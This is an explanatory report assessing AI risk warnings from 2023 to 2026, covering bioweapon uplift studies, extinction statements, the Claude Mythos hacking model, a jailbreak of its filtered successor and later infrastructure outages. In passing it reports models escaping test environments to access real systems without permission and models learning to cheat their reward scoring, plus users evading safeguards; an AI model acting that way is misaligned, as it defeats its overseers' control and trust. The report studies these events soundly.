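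The sentence names a harm but gives no cause, probability or date. People who disagreed about all three could therefore easily sign it, but nobody can score it as a forecast. It is a claim about priorities, and a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, just as governments guard against nuclear war without expecting one next year.

### A warning with a deadline

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias and misinformation as problems that had already arrived or soon would. He most wanted the senators to consider the risks he expected in two to three years, and was especially worried that people would use AI to cause large-scale destruction with biology. He placed the threat to humanity as a whole further off, without giving a date, and wrote that it "might sound like science fiction"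 but was "at least potentially real".

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that an attacker cannot find in textbooks or on Google. They found that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei warned that "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", there was a "substantial risk" that systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years. That could give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

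He was forecasting what AI would be able to do if safeguards were lacking. He did not say that anyone would carry out an attack, and he put no number on "substantial".

The extrapolation rested on three trends. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods became twice as efficient every year. Multiplying the low estimates and then the high ones gives the yearly growth in what he called a system's power:

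2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7  and  5 × 2 × 2 = 20

Power would grow about 32-fold over two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the high rate. Even with an exact figure instead of this wide range, the senators would not have known how much power a model needs before it can replace an expert's knowledge. Amodei had measurements to support the growth, but used his judgment to estimate the point at which it would become dangerous.

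*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records what Amodei told the senators aloud. His spoken remarks were shorter than his written testimony and left out the words about guardrails. He said that AI might fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". He added that Anthropic had put safeguards on its own models, but a listener could easily have missed that the forecast depended on such measures. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony and still said in his opening remarks that the worst biological dangers might be less than two years away.

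The press shortened the warning further. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* changed the two to three years to "as little as two years". The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) also included the claim that AI "could cause human extinction", a risk for which Amodei had given no timeline.

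### Could a chatbot help plan an attack?

Researchers soon began to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment by RAND, an American research institute, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two also had a chatbot. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

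Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023, but they had not measured how far beyond, so their result did not contradict a forecast about 2025 or 2026. They also thought that the teams' skills probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. Only four teams used the internet alone, so differences in skill could have hidden a real effect.

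OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) then reported a larger experiment. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the improvement as mild at most.

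Amodei had worried about people without expertise, yet in this experiment the experts gained more, perhaps because experts ask better questions and notice bad answers. But OpenAI had given the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests, so the comparison between the groups is not fair.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned readers not to treat either experiment as conclusive. OpenAI's experiment had 100 participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Both experiments tested what people could write down, but an attacker would also have to make a working weapon.

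### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, researchers at the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks that represented the work of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use a chatbot.

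The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Before the results were known, biology experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted the outcome, and the researchers made their own assumptions to decide how many people to recruit.

| Share completing the central tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
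| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people without chatbots succeeded, compared with four of the 77 who had them. The specialists had overestimated the novices in both groups, especially those with chatbots.

The trial is weaker evidence against the specialists' forecast than it appears from the table. There were only nine successes in all, so chance could have hidden a real benefit. The researchers calculated that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When they combined the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The specialists had predicted that chatbots would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (from 12% to 27%), which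 is within that range. People with chatbots also got further through nearly every task and did somewhat better at growing cells.

Using the chatbots lowered participants' opinion of them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots came to think the chatbots helped less, while those without became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

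Many people took the result as a sign that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", skill that comes only from practice and that a chatbot cannot pass on in text. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations and found a simpler problem, which was that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice, so this barrier may be temporary. A week earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. SecureBio has a reason to stress the danger because it exists to reduce this risk, but Hong and colleagues had also seen chatbots recommend the wrong materials.

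### Safeguards, and the people who evaded them

AI companies acted before the trial's results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make known weapons. Anthropic says these protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterward, limits on access, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

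In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach the "high" risk level for biology under its own safety rules. OpenAI said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In July, it applied its stronger safeguards to a new product, ChatGPT agent, though it acknowledged having no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

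These were precautions against a possible harm, like the staged release of GPT-2, but this time the companies also published evidence of people trying to get around them. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could be used for either medicine or weapons. All the scientists had reached Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

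In one case, the filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more harmful. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and soon began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher studying dangerous forms of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Someone else used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also allowed most of the work in the two remaining cases, which concerned toxins, because Anthropic had designed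 the filters to stop novices from making known weapons.

Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm and wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It searched a month of activity linked to institutions in rival states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases support Amodei's warning only indirectly. He had feared that AI would give dangerous abilities to many people who lacked them, but the people in these cases were trained scientists who already had laboratories. The cases do show that people with relevant skills wanted Claude's help enough to disguise who they were, and that one company's refusals are of limited use when another company's model will answer.

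### Was Amodei right?

The lower end of Amodei's range, two years, fell on 25 July 2025, when the novices in Active Site's trial were halfway through their eight weeks. They were using the best models then available, without the filters, and the models did not measurably help them finish. Similar tests, with the protection removed, helped to settle arguments about the year 2000 bug. The result counts strongly against the newspaper version of the warning, that AI might make bioweapons widely available in as little as two years. It also means that safeguards cannot explain why 2025 passed quietly, because the models were not yet good enough at this work for safeguards to matter much.

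When the three years ended in July 2026, the models were better but the evidence was thinner. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its newest ones. This doubt did not prove that the newest models were dangerous, but models had certainly become better at answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with chatbots did far better than those without them at biology problems they could solve on a computer. It is unknown whether they could have done the same in a laboratory in the summer of 2026.

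No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. This is weak evidence about whether Amodei's forecast was right. He had not predicted an attack, and such attacks were extremely rare before chatbots existed, so three years without one were likely either way.

His warning is even harder to score because it was conditional. He had said what might happen without safeguards, and the leading companies, including his own, then adopted them. He could say that the safeguards prevented the harm, but the public evidence for this is modest. The strongest evidence is the bird flu case, in which filters denied a researcher the stronger models, though nobody has accused that researcher of planning an attack. The two-year date was too soon. The three-year forecast is unresolved, but tests of the 2026 models with their filters removed, like those Hong and colleagues ran on the 2025 models, could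 still settle it.

### The critics of 2023

Many AI researchers rejected the warnings from the start. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe", a view Mouton and colleagues cited among the disagreements they meant their experiment to inform. In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with models anyone could download for free. The same month Yann LeCun of Meta, which published such models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying".

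Amodei's testimony gave critics some grounds to suspect a commercial motive. He wanted every new model to pass rigorous safety tests before release, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. He also said that attackers might turn to freely available models. But he accepted that the tests might substantially slow the whole industry, including his own company. And a commercial motive cannot explain why Bengio and Russell, who were university professors, signed the same statement. LeCun's employer also had a commercial interest, but in the opposite position.

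Other critics thought the warnings would damage public trust in science or distract from the harm AI was already doing. Researchers have since tested the second claim in experiments. Both objections are about the warnings' effects, so they would apply even if the warnings were true.

Some listeners believed in the danger but distrusted the companies. Senator Josh Hawley came to the July hearing to learn about the risks of AI and took them seriously, but he did not conclude that the people describing them should be in charge. He said he had no interest in the companies' profits, and that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

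### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

The pessimists' reputation suffered most in August 2025. OpenAI had raised expectations for GPT-5, but many users found it only a modest improvement. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike intelligence. Instead, several companies had models of about the same quality.

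Sacks had a point about that story. If one company had been about to take a runaway lead, the gaps between the leading models should have been widening, and they were not. But hardly anyone had said it would happen by August 2025. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that April, put the leap in 2027. One company racing ahead was also only one of the ways people thought AI might become dangerous, since several equally powerful systems could be just as hard to control as one.

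Pessimists also disputed that progress had slowed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI's o3 reached about an hour and a half in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours, in line with the trend of earlier years. People who were disappointed that GPT-5 fell short of its advertising had less reason to be if they compared it with o3, released four months earlier.

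Russell gave a different answer in an interview with MIT Technology Review later that year. He said the argument had never depended on the danger being close. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would tell them to come back in 2066. The comparison rebuts the idea that a delay makes a danger disappear, but it is less persuasive to sceptics who doubt that the danger exists, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

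Some people who took the risk seriously thought their own side had been careless. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worried that colleagues who forecast human-level AI within a very few years risked looking like the boy who cried wolf.

### "Gambling with our lives"

The mood changed again in the summer of 2026. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported his charge that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Coxon said their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on the companies,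 though he did not call it fake. He also said his colleagues saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

Coxon wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

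Unlike the signatories of 2023, Hubinger gave both a probability and a period. Coxon's claim was different, but the two were soon confused. In September, Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, described a researcher who put the chance that humanity would be wiped out by 2030 at over 10%. This seems to combine Hubinger's odds with Coxon's date. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and if a 10% risk were spread evenly over it, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030.

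The posts drew 142 million views on X within two days, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). VandeHei and Allen found this odd, because Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years and Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune's headline on an Associated Press report, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), made him sound more senior by referring to what he had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had spent those three years at two companies.

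Politicians of both parties took up the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were racing blindly to build a "death machine". Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

Journalists disagreed about how to interpret the warnings. Stanciuc took Hubinger at his word and saw "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. VandeHei and Allen pointed out that people inside the labs see new models before anyone else, so they may be alarmed by progress the public has not seen. But they also understood why the companies' message sounded suspicious to people who mostly used AI as a better search engine. A company that warns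 of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster invites accusations of hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". Jetelina wondered whether the warnings were accurate, a way to raise share prices before a stock market flotation, or a distraction from other complaints about AI. She said she did not know, but guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and marketing explains them poorly, since he was leaving the industry and accusing his employer of recklessness while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but a warning that a company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to reassure investors. Marketing better explains warnings from chief executives, who can stress how powerful their technology is and present their own company as the safest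 one to build it. None of this shows that Coxon or Hubinger was right, because sincere people with inside knowledge can share the same mistake, especially if they work together every day.

Anthropic published its report on biological misuse two days after Coxon resigned, so the two stories reached readers together. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* covered both and said that Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "potential plots" but said Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went furthest, stating that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic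 had not said.

Some readers reacted by doubting all such coverage. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated it without asking questions. The complaint was partly fair, because nobody outside the company could check its account. Anthropic had withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques involved to protect the scientists and avoid spreading dangerous knowledge.

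### Why survival proves so little

Humanity's survival in the more than three years since the extinction statement is hardly any evidence against it, though people often treat it as such. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, as Hubinger roughly does, and another gives no chance. By Bayes' rule, ten years of survival should lower an undecided observer's confidence in the first person only from 50% to 47%.

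Human extinction caused by AI would prove such a warning right, but nobody would be left to record it. A warning of extinction can therefore never be rated "borne out", and it cannot be rated "wrong" for a very long time.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory. Insurers have such records and astronomers have such a theory, but people estimating the chance of extinction from AI have neither. They also cannot build a track record by forecasting events that happen at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on these estimates, which look more precise than the guesses behind them.

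Their argument is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10%, but it does not show that the risk is small, because it applies equally to an estimate of one in a million. People also cannot learn the probability of a full nuclear war by waiting to see how many occur, but they still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

It is more useful to check the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. Most versions of the argument require AI systems to become more capable than people at many tasks, to act against their developers' wishes, and to do so in ways the developers cannot stop. Each of these steps leaves evidence. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 did so without their developers' authorisation, which supports part of the argument, but the companies were able to pause their tests and add safeguards afterwards.

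If a leap in ability should make people more worried about AI, a disappointing model should make them at least a little less worried. Pessimists who dismissed GPT-5 as irrelevant could not consistently treat the next impressive model as confirmation of their fears. They could avoid this inconsistency by saying in advance what would reassure them. Hubinger came close to doing so when he complained that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment, since a plan that independent researchers had tested would presumably lower his estimate of the risk.

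In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a warning that people will be able to check sooner. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He was concerned that developers reward models for high scores instead of real helpfulness, and that models are learning to cheat the scoring. If "high" means 50%, and nothing of the kind has happened by November 2029, an observer who began undecided between Christiano and someone who saw no risk should be only 33% confident in Christiano. That is a far bigger loss of confidence than Hubinger would face after ten years. But Christiano gave no number, and people would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover.

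## Claude Mythos and the warning about AI hacking, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days, critics dismissed the warning as hype. Two months later Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public, but three days after that it temporarily withdrew the model because of a US government order. In November, email, flights, banking and a spy agency's network all failed within six days. Officials found no attack behind the failures, but some people took them as proof that AI had become as dangerous as the warnings said. Some of the failures seem to have come from hurried repairs to flaws that AI had found.

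### A head start for defenders

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take control of the computer. An exploit is a working method for using that mistake. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported Anthropic's claims that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found critical ones in every widely used operating system and web browser. When Anthropic announced the model, 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no fix.

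Anthropic gave its reasons in a 245-page technical report, the *System Card* (2026). The company's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. In tests, the model had found and exploited, without human guidance, "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. This skill can help defenders repair a program before anyone attacks it, or help criminals break in. Anthropic wrote that if the model were widely available, it could "accelerate offensive exploitation".

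The company therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and limited its use to security work. The first partners in the scheme, called Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

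The plan was to give these organisations a head start. *The tech fragility is here* (Saul, 2026) recalled that Anthropic expected other companies' models to catch up within months. Howard had compared OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 to the way security researchers handle newly found flaws. The comparison suits Mythos much better, because programmers could repair specific flaws in a browser within a few months, while nobody could change the public's tendency to believe fake articles in that time.

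### "Too dangerous to release", again

The system card explains in fairly dry terms that Claude Mythos's "large increase in capabilities" had led Anthropic "not to make it generally available". A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this. Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low", a judgment that covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and AI that speeds up AI research. It discussed hacking in a separate chapter and evidently thought the risk serious enough to withhold a product, but it did not describe hacking as a threat to civilisation.

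Many readers got a more frightening version. Scientific American wrote under its headline that the company "says Mythos is too dangerous to release publicly". The Week's *The fear over Anthropic's new AI model Mythos* described the model as "uniquely powerful". In the New York Times, the columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist group and small country could hack any major infrastructure system. Another outlet asked in a headline whether Mythos was an "AI nightmare waiting to happen".

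In 2019 reporters had turned OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2 into a firm claim of danger. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos gave reporters more basis for such a claim. The company's website said the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe, so a headline that said "too dangerous" was close to what the company meant. Friedman went further than Anthropic had, but an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid needs more than a browser flaw. He also has to get into the right network and avoid the people and programs that guard it.

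Banks and regulators took the warning seriously. Within about ten days, German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified.

### Testing the sceptics' arguments

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, responded almost at once. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he admitted that he had not been able to use the model but bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". He then argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made one of its tests too easy, that free models could already do much of the same work, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played," he wrote. He disputed how urgent the danger was,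 but still thought the demonstration proved that governments and companies needed to prepare.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case at more length in Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*

The complaint about the easy test concerned "sandboxing", which confines a program such as a browser so that an attacker who takes control of it still cannot reach the rest of the computer. Newport quoted Philo Groves, one of several people who had examined the published exploits, as saying that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common protections turned off. Groves added that the attack built on flaws an earlier Anthropic model had found. This is a good objection to the claim that Mythos had shown it could take over a stranger's computer through Firefox, but a weaker one to Project Glasswing, because a flaw inside the sandbox still needs repairing.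 Attackers can combine it with another flaw that lets them out.

The argument about free models rested mainly on an experiment by Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's discovery of a flaw that had gone unnoticed for decades in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Fort tested eight cheap or freely downloadable models on the same flaw, and all eight detected it. Newport also cited the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, who reported that small models "recovered much of the same analysis".

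A reader pointed out in a comment on Newport's article that the head of Hugging Face had been quoting Fort's work, so Newport had counted one experiment twice. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that its researchers had given each model the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, and that the results were an upper bound on what the models could do alone.

Recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program consists of 20,000 functions (short blocks of code), one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. A researcher who shows the model only the faulty function will record a perfect score, but one who runs it on the whole program will get one real flaw and about 1,000 false ones, and someone will have to check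 them all. AISLE anticipated this objection and argued that well-designed software could narrow the search for a small model, as Anthropic's own system did for Mythos. That may be true, but Fort's experiment did not test it.

Newport's best evidence for gradual progress was a comparison with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a well-known test of hacking skill, Opus scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%. He called the improvement solid but incremental. Opus had also found more than 500 exploitable zero-day flaws before Mythos was publicly known. In 2024, researchers had reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known vulnerabilities they gave it, compared with almost none for GPT-3.5.

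A gain of 16.5 points can be more important than it sounds. Mythos failed on 16.9% of the tasks and Opus on 33.4%, so the failure rate fell by half. The gain also grows when a job has several steps, as most real attacks do. If an attack took five steps, each as hard as an average task in the test and independent of the others, the chances of completing all five would be

0.666⁵ ≈ 13%  and  0.831⁵ ≈ 40%

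The newer model would succeed three times as often. Real steps are not equally hard or independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest rise in a test score could lead to a sharp rise in working exploits. Newport was still right that Mythos continued a steady improvement, which specialists had been watching for years, and that much of the press had described it as sudden and unexpected.

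He was also right that Anthropic had asked the public to take a great deal on trust. He wanted readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody independent had checked them. In this case the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had done so after getting early access to Mythos. It found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, Scientific American reported. No model had been able to complete those tasks before April 2025.

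The institute acknowledged that its simulated targets had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The 73% therefore measured the model's skill but did not show how well Mythos would have done in April against a company that was watching for intruders.

Martin thought Mythos was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech and advised two presidents, said that many of his colleagues considered it "pretty much what was expected". He expected the real harm to be far below the worst case, but still thought every defender should take Mythos seriously. Both men noticed that the people raising the alarm had something to gain. Martin observed that security chiefs and the companies that sell to them rarely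 suffer for predicting disaster.

Others praised Anthropic for holding the model back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it was lucky that such a model was in the hands of a public-spirited company. Ingram agreed that the plan sounded altruistic but expected hostile groups to get similar models eventually. Both points could be right even if Mythos was part of a steady improvement rather than a sudden leap, because one model will still be the first that helps criminals enough to justify a delay.

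The evidence supported Anthropic's claim about what its model could do. An outside body confirmed that Mythos was very good at hacking, and nobody showed that the small models could search a whole operating system unaided. It is still unclear how far ahead of its rivals Mythos was in April, but the company had said all along that the lead would be short.

### Released, banned and released again

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but came with filters to prevent misuse. Marcus responded in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended, and that a model that had been too dangerous in April was now on sale to anyone. He recalled that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both now at Anthropic, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating the same play, "scare, hype, release", for seven years.

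His account leaves out Anthropic's system card from April, which described work on safeguards for models that the public would be able to use. A later release with safeguards was therefore in line with the plan. But people now needed to know whether the filters worked. Fable was much safer than Mythos if they did, but if people could get round them, Anthropic had released the model it had warned about.

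The US government soon decided that people could get round them. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic under export-control law to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the newer version of the restricted model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company complied by disabling both models for every customer.

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Before the launch, the US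 government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the filters, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

Anthropic thought that no company could yet build a model that resisted every jailbreak, and that someone would probably find a broad way past the filters eventually. It aimed to make each bypass either narrow or expensive, and it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to watch for misuse.

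Hacking is especially hard to filter because defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws, and often differ only in their intentions, which a filter cannot detect. A filter that blocks every request to find flaws also stops programmers who want to fix them, and many users had already complained that Fable refused too much. If the filter allows requests that seem defensive, attackers can pretend to be defenders, so a company can choose which mistake to make more often but cannot avoid both.

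Marcus took the release as evidence that the model had never been that dangerous, while the government treated the model as too dangerous even with safeguards. Anthropic defended its product with the argument that sceptics had used against it in April, that other models could do the same thing. This was consistent with its earlier warnings only if the jailbreak unlocked ordinary abilities and not the ones that had made Mythos special. Anthropic said this was the case, but outsiders could not easily check.

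The ban is also poor evidence about the danger, because Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cited a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

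In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic announced on 30 June that officials had relaxed the controls, and by 1 July Fable was back online around the world. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal experts test its strongest models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. These terms gave both sides a better way to discuss the next bypass than an unexplained order, though they did not solve the filtering problem.

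The episode complicates the charge that the April warning was an advertisement. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warning, and by June the company was preparing to go public. But Anthropic had told officials that its model was a formidable hacking tool. It then had to persuade them that a version of the model was safe to sell, and it could not sell its best product for more than two weeks.

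### Six days in November

Large computer systems began to fail on 12 November. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) and *This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collected each organisation's explanations.

| Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden defect in a July fix, a surge of traffic, and almost 14% of capacity already offline |
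| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic systems; all departures stopped for over four hours | Trouble during a contractor's work on the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other banks | A "technical issue" |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | "Temporary degradation" during routine maintenance |

Airlines cancelled more than 9,100 flights that day, and the nationwide halt was the longest since 11 September 2001. Apple's online storage and payment services also went down after what the company called a faulty internal update.

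None of these organisations reported an attack. A Microsoft executive said that the email failure was neither a cyberattack nor "an issue caused by AI tooling". On 18 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters, "We are not under systemic attack," and said there was no evidence that the failures were connected.

But Rubio also said that repairing vulnerabilities can briefly disrupt a system, and others thought this explained much of the disruption. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, described a Washington Sun report that cited three people familiar with private talks in Congress. They said that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on hurried patches (updates that repair flaws) for vulnerabilities that AI had found. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched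 patches to the NSA and bank failures, according to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*.

The suggested chain of events begins with AI finding flaws faster than people used to, which leads software makers to issue more patches. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to work out what was wrong, so every organisation that uses the program has to install the patch before an attacker uses the flaw against it. The more patches there are, the less time staff have to test each one, and an untested patch may break something else.

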